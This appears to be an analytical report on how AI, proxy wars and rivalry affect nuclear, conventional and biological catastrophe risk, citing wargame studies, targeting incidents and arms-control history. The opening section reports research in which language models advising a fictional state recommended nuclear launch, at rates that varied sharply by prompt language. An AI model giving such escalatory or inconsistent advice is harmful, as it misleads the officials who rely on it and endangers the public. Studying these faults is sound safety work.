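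The language a model is used in can change its advice. In Touchent (2026), *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, nine models advised a fictional state that was about to finish a contest with a rival unable to retaliate. The rules made launching a nuclear weapon the surest way to win. When the two sides were level, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 93% of 30 runs in English but 17% of 30 runs in Japanese. Five of the other models launched in most runs in either language. Touchent didn't test Chinese, so the results don't show how American and Chinese AI advisers would differ, but they suggest that testing a model in one language isn't enough to trust it in another.

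### What a game without stakes can show

These experiments can reveal weaknesses in AI advice before anyone depends on it, such as contradictory answers to the same question or a recommendation that changes completely when a deadline is added. They reveal much less about how a president would respond to the advice.

In *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, Panda and Reddie (2026) reject the idea that games between models can replace human wargames, because such games produce data about models, while wargames are meant to study human judgement. They suspect that the models escalate partly because the strategic writing they are trained on is mostly about threats and resolve, with relatively little about how to accept defeat or end a war. Governments also exaggerate in public how ready they are to use nuclear weapons, since deterrence depends on it, and the private discussions in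 which they express more doubt seldom reach the training data.

Human wargames have no real stakes either, but people bring fear, professional habits and knowledge of how their institutions work. In Proud Prophet, a 1983 American wargame, the players ended up in a simulated nuclear war. The shock helped turn US policy away from the belief that leaders could control nuclear escalation, according to the European Leadership Network's *Play to prevent* (2025). A similar game in which experienced officials receive AI advice would be a better test of how such advice affects decisions in a crisis than a contest between two chatbots.

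Officials who use simulations to plan can get bad advice from them. Matlin (2026), in *Position*, argues that no wargame run with language models should inform crisis response without a safety case that outsiders can audit, a documented argument that the system is safe for that use. A model may both control a player and decide what happens after each move, so it can make a simulated crisis worse in either role. Matlin would use such games only to look for faults in AI advisers.

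The evidence so far doesn't support a numerical estimate of how much AI advice raises the risk of nuclear war. None of the studies compared a government's decisions with and without AI advice. RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War* describes simulations in which nuclear use usually stayed limited and the most common outcomes were stalemates, pauses or further bargaining. Different games have produced very different levels of violence, so a percentage from any one of them should not be applied to the real world.

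### Messages and forged evidence

In a crisis, each government has to persuade the other of what it has done and what it intends to do. During the Cuban Missile Crisis, the United States showed the United Nations aerial photographs of Soviet missile sites. Today, an accused government could call such pictures AI forgeries, and a third party could circulate a fake recording of a leader ordering an attack. Even if the recording fooled people for only an hour, that could be long enough for a commander to move missiles out of storage and frighten the other side.

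*Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) predicts that AI-generated disinformation will make de-escalation somewhat harder, but that AI tools for communication and early warning could offset or even reverse this effect if governments adopt them in time. For example, faster translation and checks on suspicious recordings would help. A direct line between leaders would help more, because each could ask the other about a recording instead of judging it alone.

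### What a person in the loop needs

A leader may have only minutes to respond to a warning of a missile attack. If the leader sees one machine's conclusion, can't examine the evidence and has no time to ask anyone else, then approving the machine's recommendation is a formality. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) distinguishes having a person present from having a person in control. It cites reports that Israeli officers approved AI-assisted targets in as little as 20 seconds. Kahn and her co-authors think early reports of decisions within seconds were probably wrong, and attribute the system's use to the confidence level commanders chose to accept. If so, an army can weaken human control through its own rules even when its officers aren't in a hurry.

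People also make mistakes by trusting machines too much, a tendency called *automation bias*. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) describes how a machine's summary affects what people look at and how confident they feel, and may leave them feeling less responsible for the result. A very accurate system can make this bias worse, because people who have seen it succeed many times stop checking its output.

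Kahn and her colleagues tested 236 US Army cadets at West Point for automation bias and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. Each participant had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. They then received advice from what they believed was an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random.

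Members of the public changed their answers 11.6% of the time, and cadets 6.5%. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the advice against the picture, members of the public switched to a wrong answer suggested by the AI in 9% of trials. Cadets changed their minds nearly twice as often when they heard that the adviser had been extensively tested, which is a sensible reason to trust it more. Whether the adviser was human or AI made little difference to the cadets.

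The researchers think military training may explain the result, but the cadets were also better at the task. They had identified 77% of the aircraft correctly in the practice rounds, against 52% for the public, so they had less reason to change their answers. Everyone in the experiment also had to commit to an answer before seeing the advice, which is a useful safeguard that a commander who sees the machine's recommendation first doesn't have. The cadets could also check the advice by looking at the aircraft themselves, which a president couldn't do with a missile.

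Petrov had a reason for doubt that came from outside the warning system, which an officer rushed into approving a machine's advice lacks. Real human control requires access to the underlying evidence, a source that doesn't share the machine's faults, enough time to compare them, and an institution that lets an officer say no. Adding an explanation to the machine's advice may not be enough. Kahn and her co-authors cite research in which simplistic or mentally demanding explanations increased misplaced trust.

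Another approach is for people to set the mission and leave more of its execution to machines. *Meaningful Human Command* (2026) argues for this because direct human control over every action loses the speed that makes AI useful. The approach may suit a ship defending itself against incoming missiles, but it suits a confrontation between nuclear powers less well, because an order to fire on one drone can have consequences that nobody considered when setting the mission.

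### Whether AI could calm a crisis

People make terrible mistakes without AI, sometimes by ignoring a machine. In 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. According to Kahn and her co-authors, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification. Greater trust in the system would have prevented the deaths.

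AI could also usefully slow a decision down. It could search for an innocent explanation of an alarm, compare the alarm with past false ones, or point out that a proposed strike would hit missiles the rival might consider part of its nuclear force. Panda and Reddie suggest a similar role in wargames, where a model could help human players think through an adversary's likely responses. Jensen's results suggest asking such a model several times and treating disagreement between its answers as a reason for caution.

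Rivalry affects how leaders use any time that AI gives them. If AI detects an attack five minutes earlier, they can spend those minutes checking the warning, or they can strike five minutes sooner, especially if they think the rival's AI is faster than their own. Rendall and colleagues fear that this pressure to act quickly could eventually lead states to delegate the launch decision to AI.

A country whose nuclear forces can survive an attack has much less reason to rush its response. It can require a second, independent source before it acts on an AI warning, and have its officers record their own judgement before they see the AI's output. The United States or China could adopt these rules without the other's agreement, and doing so would make the other safer.

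## How proxy wars spread AI weapons and draw in great powers

American and Chinese troops have not fought each other since the Korean armistice of 1953, but both countries provide weapons to others that are at war. Such a war could raise the risk of an AI catastrophe through four channels, and the evidence for them is very uneven:

- *Testing*: the war supplies combat data, money and urgency for autonomous weapons, which find or attack targets with little human help.
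- *Diffusion*: weapons and know-how reach the client, and then militias and criminals.
- *Escalation*: the war pulls the patrons towards fighting each other.
- *Linkage*: anger over the war sinks agreements on unrelated subjects.

Three recent wars supply most of the new evidence, though none of them is a proxy war in every respect.

### Three recent wars

Russia invaded Ukraine with its own army in February 2022, so only the West is fighting through someone else. Many Ukrainians object to calling the war a proxy war, because the term suggests they are fighting for the West rather than for their own country. China says it is neutral, but its companies sell motors, batteries and electronics that end up in both sides' drones.

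The war with Iran is less clearly a proxy war, because the United States and Israel started it themselves by bombing Iran on 28 February 2026. It could still be a proxy war for Russia or China if they have helped Iran hit American forces. An April ceasefire collapsed in July. By 23 November, talks had stalled and the two sides were still exchanging strikes, though less intensely than at the start, according to ABC News' *Iran live updates* (2026).

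India and Pakistan's four-day conflict in May 2025 was hardly a proxy war, since they were fighting over their own dispute. On 22 April, gunmen killed 26 people near Pahalgam, in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement, and on 7 May India struck nine sites in Pakistan and Pakistani-controlled Kashmir. China had supplied about four-fifths of Pakistan's arms imports over the previous five years, and Pakistan's Chinese J-10C fighters fired Chinese missiles at an Indian air force that included French Rafales. Pakistan said it had shot down five Indian aircraft, and later raised its claim to six. India admitted losing some aircraft, but not six, and later said it had shot down five Pakistani fighters, which Pakistan denied. American officials told Reuters that a J-10 had shot down at least two Indian jets, including a Rafale.

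An Indian general also said that China had passed Pakistan live information about Indian deployments. Pakistan denied relying on outside help. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which is usually critical of Beijing, concluded that calling the conflict a "proxy war" may overstate China's role in starting it, but that China used it to test and advertise its weapons.

### Testing

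A small attack drone usually depends on a pilot who watches its camera and steers it by radio. Jamming often breaks that link as the drone nears its target. Ukrainian and Russian engineers have therefore added software that locks on to a target the pilot has picked and steers the drone the rest of the way. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, estimated in 2025 that autonomous navigation raises the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20% to 70–80%. A person still chooses the target, but jamming gives both armies a reason to let software do more of the flying and eventually choose the target too.

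Software that recognises targets has to learn from pictures of real ones, which are often dirty, half hidden or under nets, and peacetime armies have few such pictures. Ukraine's Defence Ministry has about 5 million battlefield images and video frames on Avengers AI Labs, a platform where approved companies train and test their models (Antoniuk, *Ukraine to give Britain access to battlefield data to train AI*, 2026). The ministry says that systems trained on this data analyse more than 100,000 drone video feeds a month and help identify about 70% of enemy targets.

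*Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) reports a less favourable view from a Ukrainian drone developer, who said that automatic targeting catches fewer than half of targets because of camouflage. The article also cites Pentagon data from 2024, now rather old, on Maven, the American targeting system. Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, and its accuracy fell below 30% in bad conditions. The ministry's 70% figure covers targets that people find with the help of software, so it doesn't necessarily contradict the developer's estimate.

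The United States has relied heavily on Maven in its war on Iran. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) describes how Maven combined radar, satellite and drone data, identified the unit best placed to hit each target and suggested weapons. The White House says American forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, about one every four minutes.

One strike on the first day hit a primary school in the town of Minab and killed more than 170 people, most of them children. The site had once been part of a military compound, and the American database still listed it that way. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cites sources who in March blamed the people who compile target lists years in advance, and said an internet search would have found the school. In September Bloomberg described the findings of an unpublished Pentagon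 inquiry. *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026) summarises them as outdated intelligence, a wrong classification, compressed timelines and heavy reliance on AI. Some analysts had noticed changes at the site, but nobody had added them to the main database.

These accounts differ less than their headlines do. People made the original mistake, and a process built for speed left less time to catch it. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that the Pentagon has responded with more AI, and that some experts want software to check targets against services such as Google Maps. Such a check might well have saved the school.

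Military demand can also weaken the limits that AI companies set. Klare reports that the Pentagon, which had combined Anthropic's Claude with Maven in late 2024, barred the company for refusing to work on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, then recruited OpenAI and others to replace Anthropic. The dispute was already public in the first days of the war, so the war probably didn't cause it, but the dispute shows how easily a military customer can replace a supplier that refuses a request.

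There is good evidence that wars speed up military AI. It is conjecture that this raises the risk of an AI catastrophe, because software that recognises tanks has little in common with a system that people could lose control of. The most likely way it could raise the risk is by shaping officers' habits. Officers who have approved a machine's targets every few minutes in Iran may expect to work the same way against China, where a mistaken strike could hit a nuclear missile. But combat also exposes faults, and it is better for an army to find them in a smaller war than in one over Taiwan.

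### Diffusion

Ukraine has used its combat data to win technology and support. In January 2026 it set up the Dataroom, where Ukrainian companies can train algorithms on military data with help from the American firm Palantir (Gosselin-Malo, 2026, *Ukraine feeds sensitive military data to Palantir AI for training*). In April, Ukraine promised Germany access to battlefield data. In June, Hale (2026) reported that Enabled Intelligence would train drone AI on 500,000 hours of drone footage from the war (*'Half a million hours of Ukraine conflict drone footage' to be used*).

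Britain signed its own agreement on 24 August. Up to 12 British arms companies may now train models on the Avengers data but may not take the data out of Ukraine's system, according to Mukhina (2026), in *Ukraine is opening access to 5 million frames of real combat*. That rule protects the images better than it protects what models learn from them, because a company presumably has to take its trained model out of the system to use it.

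The technology is already moving beyond the battlefield. The UK government's *New partnership set to see the UK and Ukraine develop battle winning* announces that the partnership's first project will turn buried fibre-optic cables into AI sensors to protect a British base from "protestors and hostile actors", and that airports, prisons and railways could follow. A defence source told Rozouvan (2026) that Britain is also considering using data from Ukraine's Avengers Labs for target identification and decision support (*UK considering using Ukraine's Avengers Labs data for target identification*).

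Militias lack the laws and courts that limit how Britain uses such tools. The Iran war is a more worrying case. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) described a growing market of Chinese companies, some with links to the Chinese army, that use AI and public data to expose the movements of American forces. In late February, one of them, MizarVision, published labelled satellite pictures of American fighters, tankers and surveillance aircraft in the Middle East. American defence intelligence officials thought Iran's Revolutionary Guard was using the material to plan strikes, according to ABC News reporting relayed in IBTimes UK's *Chinese Firms Used AI Satellites to Show Iran Exactly Where US Troops*. Anyone with an internet connection could see pictures that once only states with spy satellites could have made.

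Washington put sanctions on MizarVision and on a second company, The Earth Eye, which the US State Department accuses in its *Fact Sheet* of supplying imagery to Iran. It also targeted Chang Guang, a satellite company that VOA, the US government's broadcaster, says photographed American and allied bases at Iran's request. American officials had earlier accused the same company of helping Russian forces and the Houthis, an Iran-backed militia in Yemen.

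Patrons have lost control of weapons they gave to proxies. The United States gave Afghan fighters more than 2,000 Stinger anti-aircraft missiles in the late 1980s, then spent much of the next decade trying to buy back those that remained. Buying back targeting software would not work, because whoever returned it could keep a copy. But the software goes out of date as the enemy changes its camouflage and jamming, and it is useless without drones and explosives.

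The spread of these weapons is well documented, but drones alone fall far short of what researchers in this field call a catastrophe. Ukrainian officials say the country made more than two million drones in 2024. If a million drones each killed one person, it would be a horrifying massacre, but it would kill about one person in 8,000 worldwide. The AI models that might cause something worse spread mainly because companies release them or thieves steal them, and there is little sign that proxy wars have changed that. The more serious danger from cheap autonomous weapons is that a client could use them against a great power's nuclear forces.

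### Escalation

Ukraine has come close to doing that. In May 2024 a Ukrainian drone damaged a radar at Armavir in southern Russia that helps warn Moscow of nuclear attack, and American officials worried about how Russia would react. On 1 June 2025 Ukraine launched 117 drones from trucks hidden inside Russia against air bases that house long-range bombers, some of which can carry nuclear weapons. Ukraine said it hit 41 aircraft, while American officials estimated that it hit about 20 and destroyed perhaps ten of them. Ukraine's security service said some of the drones could use AI to continue on a planned route if they lost their signal.

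Russia did not treat either attack as the start of a nuclear war. But a client had attacked forces that its patrons would hardly have dared to attack themselves, and Russian officers had to judge how involved the patrons were.

The superpowers' most serious confrontation of this kind came in October 1973. Egypt and Syria, which the Soviet Union had armed, attacked Israel on 6 October, and within days both superpowers were flying weapons to their clients. A ceasefire on 22 October failed, and Israeli forces surrounded Egypt's Third Army. On the evening of 24 October, Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev proposed that the superpowers send troops together and warned that the Soviet Union might act alone if the United States refused.

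President Nixon's senior advisers met late that night, without Nixon, and raised the alert level of American forces worldwide, including nuclear forces, to DEFCON 3. The United States also pressed Israel to spare the trapped army. The alert surprised Soviet leaders, who decided not to call an alert of their own. Egypt dropped its request for superpower troops, and on 25 October the UN Security Council agreed to send a force with no troops from its five permanent members.

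The risk of war in this crisis is disputed, since later accounts from Moscow suggest that Soviet leaders had no firm plan to intervene. But neither superpower had wanted a confrontation, and their relations were the best they had been since the 1940s. The confrontation happened because Israel kept advancing and Washington couldn't fully control its client. Détente therefore doesn't remove this danger while the two sides still have clients to protect.

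The Iran war has so far been more restrained. Ukrainian intelligence assessed in the spring that Russian satellites had surveyed 46 sites in the Middle East between 21 and 31 March, and that Iran had attacked military bases within days of the surveys (Reuters, in Ynet's *Russian satellites helped Iran target US and regional sites*, 2026). Reuters could not confirm the assessment, but two other security sources said Russia had shared imagery with Iran. Ukraine gains if Americans believe Russia is helping to attack them, so its account calls for some caution.

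Patrons that want to avoid a war can choose not to escalate over weak evidence. On 17 July Iranian missiles killed three American soldiers at an air base in Jordan. American officials said that Iran had obtained high-resolution satellite images from Chinese sources before the strike, according to Ynet's *Iran obtained Chinese satellite images before deadly strike on US troops* (2026), which relays *The Wall Street Journal*. The officials did not name the suppliers or accuse the Chinese government of direct involvement. Washington complained, and Beijing rejected the claim and asked for evidence, but neither moved towards a fight.

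History gives good reason to think that wars fought by client states raise the risk of nuclear war. How AI would change that risk is still conjecture, but it is better grounded than the claims about testing and diffusion. On the night of 24 October, a false alarm from an AI system would have increased the danger, but better AI analysis could have reduced it, for example by showing that Soviet troops were not on their way.

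### The stability–instability paradox

Nuclear weapons may make smaller wars more common. In 1965 the political scientist Glenn Snyder suggested that the surer two states are that neither will start a nuclear war, the safer they may feel fighting smaller ones. Political scientists call this the *stability–instability paradox*.

For example, suppose a government would gain 1 from a small war but lose 100 if the war turned nuclear. If the chance of nuclear escalation is 2%, the war isn't worth starting. If steadier deterrence cuts that chance to 0.5%, the war becomes worthwhile, and ten such wars would carry a combined risk of about 5%. At 2%, the government would have started none of them and avoided that risk entirely.

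India and Pakistan are the usual example. In 1999, a year after both tested nuclear weapons, Pakistani troops crossed into the Kargil district of Indian-controlled Kashmir, and the two countries fought a limited war. In 2025 India struck much deeper into Pakistan, hitting targets that included an air base close to the headquarters that manages Pakistan's nuclear arsenal. On 8 May JD Vance, the American vice-president, called the fighting "none of our business", but the next day he urged India's prime minister to calm things down. The war drew the United States in as a mediator, although India denies that American mediation produced the ceasefire.

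The statistical evidence is less clear. Robert Rauchhaus found in 2009 that pairs of nuclear-armed states were far less likely to fight full wars but more likely to clash at lower levels, as the paradox predicts. Mark Bell and Nicholas Miller reworked the analysis in 2015 and found no significant difference at either level. There have been too few such pairs to settle the matter.

The paradox also underlies a common defence of proxy wars, which is that they have replaced worse ones. The superpowers armed each other's enemies in Vietnam and Afghanistan, and millions of people died, but Washington and Moscow never went to war with each other. If a direct war between great powers carried a 10% chance of catastrophe and a proxy war 0.2%, avoiding one direct war would offset the risk from fifty proxy wars. These numbers are invented, but for catastrophic risk the defence works even if proxy wars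 only occasionally replace direct ones.

The argument that proxy wars replace direct war between great powers fails if fear of nuclear weapons would have prevented the direct war anyway, because the proxy war then only adds to the danger. Nothing suggests, for instance, that the superpowers would have fought each other if both had stayed out of Angola. The argument is stronger for Ukraine, because some Western leaders might have felt obliged to send troops if they could not have sent weapons. It is a reasonable argument for arming a client instead of fighting beside it, but a poor one for starting or prolonging a proxy war.

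### Linkage

In June 1979 President Carter and Brezhnev signed SALT II, a treaty that limited long-range nuclear missiles and bombers. Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan in the last week of December, and on 3 January 1980 Carter asked the Senate to put off considering the treaty. The Senate never voted on it. The war in Afghanistan, like the war in Ukraine today, was a proxy war only for the United States, which armed the forces fighting the Soviet army.

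The SALT II arms treaty was already failing when the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in December 1979, and the invasion may have ended its chances of ratification. The treaty needed two-thirds of the Senate, and a dispute over Soviet troops in Cuba had reduced its support that autumn. Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, blamed an earlier proxy war, in which Soviet advisers and Cuban troops helped Ethiopia defeat Somalia in the Ogaden region in 1978. The United States and the Soviet Union still largely kept to the treaty's limits until 1986. They had also signed major nuclear treaties while American troops were fighting in Vietnam, so a distant war doesn't always stop rivals from agreeing.

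The war in Ukraine had a similar effect on New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023, citing Western support for Ukraine as a reason. It promised to respect the limits on numbers, but inspections, which had stopped during the pandemic, did not resume. Hostile rivals may find it easier to keep to a limit than to let inspectors in, which would be a problem for any AI agreement that depends on inspection. Russia also brought the war into talks on disease by making accusations about American-backed laboratories in Ukraine.

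The Iran war delayed talks between the United States and China but did not end them. Trump asked to postpone a summit with Xi, planned for late March 2026, by about a month because of the war, according to Kyiv Post's *Chinese AI Firms Track US Troop Movements in Iran War*. *Sanctions Update* (2026), a bulletin from the law firm Steptoe, records that he still travelled to Beijing the week after Washington imposed new sanctions on 8 May. Xi then visited Washington less than two weeks after the report linking Chinese images to the soldiers' deaths appeared, and the two leaders agreed there to alert each other to serious AI incidents.

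Linkage affects AI risk more directly than the other channels do, because governments that won't meet can't agree on safeguards. The historical evidence for it is reasonable, but the events of 2026 count against it. Nobody can tell whether Trump and Xi would have agreed on more without the war, though the reason Trump gave for resisting guardrails was American leadership in AI, not Iran. The two governments kept talking partly because the evidence implicated unnamed Chinese suppliers. If it had implicated Xi himself in ordering the supplies, Trump would have found it much harder to receive him at the White House ten weeks after the soldiers died.

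## How rivalry affects biological weapons and pandemics

Hostile states can count each other's missile silos by satellite, but they have to guess at each other's biological work because a laboratory that makes biological weapons looks much like one that makes vaccines. From the early 1970s the Soviet Union took advantage of this uncertainty to build the largest biological weapons programme in history while belonging to a treaty that banned such weapons.

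### The Soviet programme

President Nixon ended the American offensive biological weapons programme in November 1969, and Britain proposed an international ban. Governments signed the Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972, and it took effect in March 1975. But the Soviet leadership had approved a huge expansion of its own programme at the end of 1971, according to *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014). The programme grew to 40 or 50 research, development and production sites. At least seven or eight factories were ready to begin mass production if a major war with the United States seemed near.

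Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation, ran much of the Soviet biological weapons programme. Zilinskas explains in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (2016) that the country's large drug and food-supplement industry gave it a believable cover. The government classified the programme even more highly than its nuclear weapons, because the Biological Weapons Convention had made it illegal. Outsiders learned its full extent only after defections (Chas, 2022). The first defector, Vladimir Pasechnik, left in 1989.

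His defection didn't end the programme. American and British leaders and officials pressed Mikhail Gorbachev and his foreign minister to close it as many as 15 times between May 1990 and July 1991. Leitenberg found Politburo documents showing that Gorbachev knew about the programme while he denied that it existed. Boris Yeltsin admitted its existence in 1992 and promised to shut it down, but he left the same military officials in charge. Russia also agreed that year to open its military laboratories to American and British visitors, then stalled until the talks broke down in 1996. Under Vladimir Putin, Russia went back to saying that the Soviet work had been purely defensive. The US State Department has said since 2021 that Russia has an offensive programme, which Russia denies.

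Rivalry was an important reason for the expansion of the Soviet biological weapons programme. Soviet generals thought the United States was ahead militarily, and feared a war with China after border fighting in 1969. They tended to copy any new American military technology. The KGB told the programme's scientists that the Americans were still developing biological weapons and that the Soviet Union therefore had to do the same.

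American openness did little to change this belief. In August 1972 the Soviet health minister toured former American weapons laboratories that were becoming cancer research centres, and complained that the visit was superficial. Soviet officials could still suspect that the work had moved to universities and private companies, and a tour of a closed laboratory could not rule that out.

Washington had also encouraged the suspicion. After 1969 the FBI and the US Army used a double agent to send Moscow false messages about a continuing secret programme, until senior officials found out and stopped them in 1971. A book by Leitenberg and Zilinskas, summarised in FAS's *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, says this deception may have strengthened Moscow's belief that the Americans were cheating. Leitenberg later concluded from interviews with Soviet officials and scientists that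 it hadn't influenced the decision. However, the messages arrived while Moscow was deciding, and the records from those years remain secret.

Other motives had little to do with the United States. The programme dated from 1928, when no other country had one. Yuri Ovchinnikov, an influential biochemist, wanted money for genetic engineering, where Soviet science had fallen behind. He reportedly said that the Communist Party wouldn't pay for ten new medicines, "but offer one weapon and you'll get full support". Zilinskas suggests that Leonid Brezhnev may also have welcomed the programme as a way to reassure colleagues who disliked détente. If so, better relations with Washington gave him a reason to expand it. The programme's advocates still won the money by citing the American threat, but the episode suggests that easing tension doesn't necessarily end secret weapons programmes.

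### A treaty without inspectors

Britain's draft of the Biological Weapons Convention included on-site checks and a ban on research, but the United States and the Soviet Union removed both. The Soviet Union didn't want foreign inspectors, and the United States thought biological weapons had so little military value that a country would gain little by cheating. A state that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, but China, France, Russia, Britain and the United States can each veto an investigation.

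Checking for biological weapons would be hard even if every country agreed to it. Fluegel (2025) explains in *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump’s UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity* that the equipment used to develop medicines can also be used to develop weapons, so an inspector can't easily tell which a laboratory is for. Some experts now think true verification may be impossible.

Negotiators came closest to an agreement in 2001, after more than six years of work on rules that would have made states declare certain laboratories and let outsiders visit them. The George W. Bush administration rejected the rules that July. It thought the visits would fail to catch a determined cheat and might expose the secrets of American drug companies and biodefence laboratories. Rivalry doesn't explain this failure well, because the Cold War had been over for a decade and several of America's allies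 wanted the agreement.

Despite the war in Ukraine, a review conference reopened the question in 2022 and set up a working group to strengthen the treaty. By the end of August 2026, the group's members had agreed or nearly agreed on 93.5% of their text, according to *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (Guthrie, 2026). They had five working days in December left to settle the rest. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, was optimistic but warned that without an agreement "the whole process risks imploding".

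If the talks succeed in December, the draft would create one body to follow new science and another to help countries cooperate on peaceful biology. It would not set up inspections, but it would list what later talks on verification might cover. Hostility between countries hasn't stopped the negotiations. At the August session, Iran and the United States, whose forces were fighting each other, both asked for more time to consider the same proposal, and the group settled that part of the text the same afternoon.

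The United States has also offered to lead an effort to enforce the convention. Trump told the UN General Assembly on 23 September 2025 that this would use "an AI verification system that everyone can trust". Russia called the idea "brilliant". The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed* noted how much the proposal departed from two decades of American opposition, but found little substance in it. Fluegel had seen no follow-up by early December 2025. He thinks AI could help by searching public information for signs of secret programmes, though no expert expects it to solve the problem alone.

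Suppose, for example, that AI monitors 10,000 laboratories, five of which secretly work on weapons. If it flags 90% of the guilty laboratories and 2% of the innocent ones, it will flag about 204, of which only four or five are guilty. Someone would have to visit them to find out which, and the treaty gives no one the right to do that. A hostile government could also cite whichever false alarms suited it. In *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons*, Lewis (2026) criticizes a related idea, calling proposals for an international agreement to stop people using AI to make biological weapons "disconnected from reality".

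### Fifteen years to explain an outbreak

An anthrax outbreak that began in April 1979 killed at least 66 people in Sverdlovsk, a closed Soviet military-industrial city now called Yekaterinburg. According to The National Interest's *Anthrax Killed Dozens in Russia in 1979 (Thanks to a Secret Bioweapon)*, the news reached the West that October, when a newspaper run by Soviet émigrés in West Germany alleged that an explosion at a military factory had released bacteria and killed as many as a thousand people. By the time Washington asked for an explanation, the KGB had taken the hospital records, and Moscow said that people had eaten contaminated meat.

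American intelligence agencies suspected a leak from a military laboratory, which would have suggested a breach of the treaty. Some American scientists doubted this, and their doubts were reasonable at the time because anthrax did occur in livestock in the region and the first press report had greatly exaggerated the deaths. In the early 1980s the Reagan administration also accused Moscow of supplying toxins for attacks in Southeast Asia, partly because of yellow spots on leaves that turned out to be mostly bee droppings. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had helped to expose that mistake, found the Soviet account of Sverdlovsk plausible when Soviet doctors presented it in the United States in 1988.

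The account was false. In May 1992 Yeltsin, who had been the Communist Party chief in Sverdlovsk during the outbreak, said that the military had caused it. Meselson then took a team to the city to interview the victims' families and map where each victim had been in early April 1979. Most had been in a narrow strip that began at a military laboratory and ran in the direction of the wind on one particular day. Tissue samples kept by two local pathologists showed that the victims had breathed the bacteria in. The team published its findings in *Science* in November 1994, more than fifteen years after the outbreak.

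They needed a new government in Moscow, access to the city and local people willing to talk. None of this was available while the two countries were enemies, so the best public clue to the Soviet programme remained in dispute throughout the 1980s. Hostility also hurt Washington, whose other accusations had made its correct one easier to dismiss.

### COVID-19 and the laboratories in Ukraine

Seven years after COVID-19 appeared in Wuhan, China and the United States still disagree about where it came from. In March 2020 a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman suggested that the US Army might have brought the virus to Wuhan, while American officials pointed to a laboratory in the city. US intelligence agencies broadly agreed that nobody had developed the virus as a weapon. They have disagreed about whether it spread from animals or escaped from a laboratory, and most have had low confidence in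 their answers. NewsNation's *Trump announces AI project to enforce bioweapons rules* (2025) reported that Trump nonetheless brought up the alleged laboratory leak when he announced his plan for enforcing the bioweapons treaty.

In June 2025 an advisory group to the World Health Organization said that most of the available evidence favoured an animal origin for Covid-19, but that it couldn't rule out a laboratory leak. China had not handed over hundreds of genetic sequences from early patients or details of the work at Wuhan's laboratories. Outsiders learn little from the refusal, because a guilty government would withhold such records and an innocent one might too if it expected a rival to use them against it.

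Russia's claims about Ukraine are much weaker. In March 2022, soon after the invasion, Russia said the United States had been funding biological weapons work in Ukrainian laboratories. The Pentagon had openly paid to make these laboratories safer and better at detecting disease, as it had once done in Russia. The UN's disarmament chief said the UN knew of no biological weapons programme in Ukraine. That November, Russia asked the Security Council to investigate. Only China voted with it, while the United States, Britain and France voted against and the other ten members abstained.

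Moscow had made such claims before. According to Leitenberg, the Soviet Union ran a campaign from 1949 until the 1980s that falsely accused the United States of using biological weapons around the world, most famously in the Korean War. False accusations do lasting damage even when few people believe them, because they use up the treaty's limited capacity for investigation and lead governments to treat the next accusation as propaganda.

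### When an outbreak looks like an attack

Suppose a rare disease breaks out near an American naval base during a crisis over Taiwan. Investigators judge that the evidence is ten times as likely if China released the disease on purpose as if the outbreak is natural. An official who put the chance of a Chinese attack at 1% before seeing the evidence should now put it at about 9%, and one who started at 20% should now put it at about 71%. Both have reasoned correctly from the same evidence, but the more suspicious official may now want to retaliate.

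Such an official couldn't count on a quick answer. When someone posted letters containing anthrax in the United States in autumn 2001, killing five people, some officials and commentators suspected Iraq. The FBI eventually traced the bacteria to a US Army laboratory, and in 2008 it named a scientist there, who had just killed himself, as the sole culprit. Three years later, a review by the National Research Council found that the scientific evidence alone couldn't prove where the bacteria had come from. The FBI could question the laboratory's staff and search its premises, but American and Chinese investigators would be unlikely to get that access in each other's countries.

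But no great power has gone to war with another over a misattributed outbreak. Moscow, Beijing and Washington traded accusations over Korea, Sverdlovsk, COVID-19 and Ukraine without attacking each other over them. The 2003 invasion of Iraq is a closer precedent. That February, the United States told the Security Council that Iraq had mobile laboratories for making biological weapons, largely on the word of an informant who later admitted he had lied. The United States invaded the next month. It might well have invaded anyway, and Iraq had no nuclear weapons to deter it. Between nuclear powers, a false accusation is more dangerous when other signs already point to an attack, because leaders may see the outbreak as the first move in a war.

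### Whether AI makes tracing easier

AI can help trace engineered organisms. Ethan Alley and colleagues showed in 2020 that a model trained on DNA designs could identify which of more than 1,300 laboratories had made a design, with about 70% accuracy. AI can also compare the genomes of new infections with known ones, and search hospital records for early cases that doctors missed.

Its weaknesses matter most in disputes between rivals. Alley's model learned from designs that laboratories had shared openly, and a secret military laboratory wouldn't share its designs. A natural strain has no designer whose habits a model could recognize. When scientists reconstructed the genome of the Sverdlovsk bacterium in 2016, they found an ordinary strain with no sign of engineering, so AI could not have shown from the genome alone that the strain came from a weapons laboratory. The map of the victims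 was much stronger evidence of where it came from, and rivals are unlikely to let each other collect such evidence.

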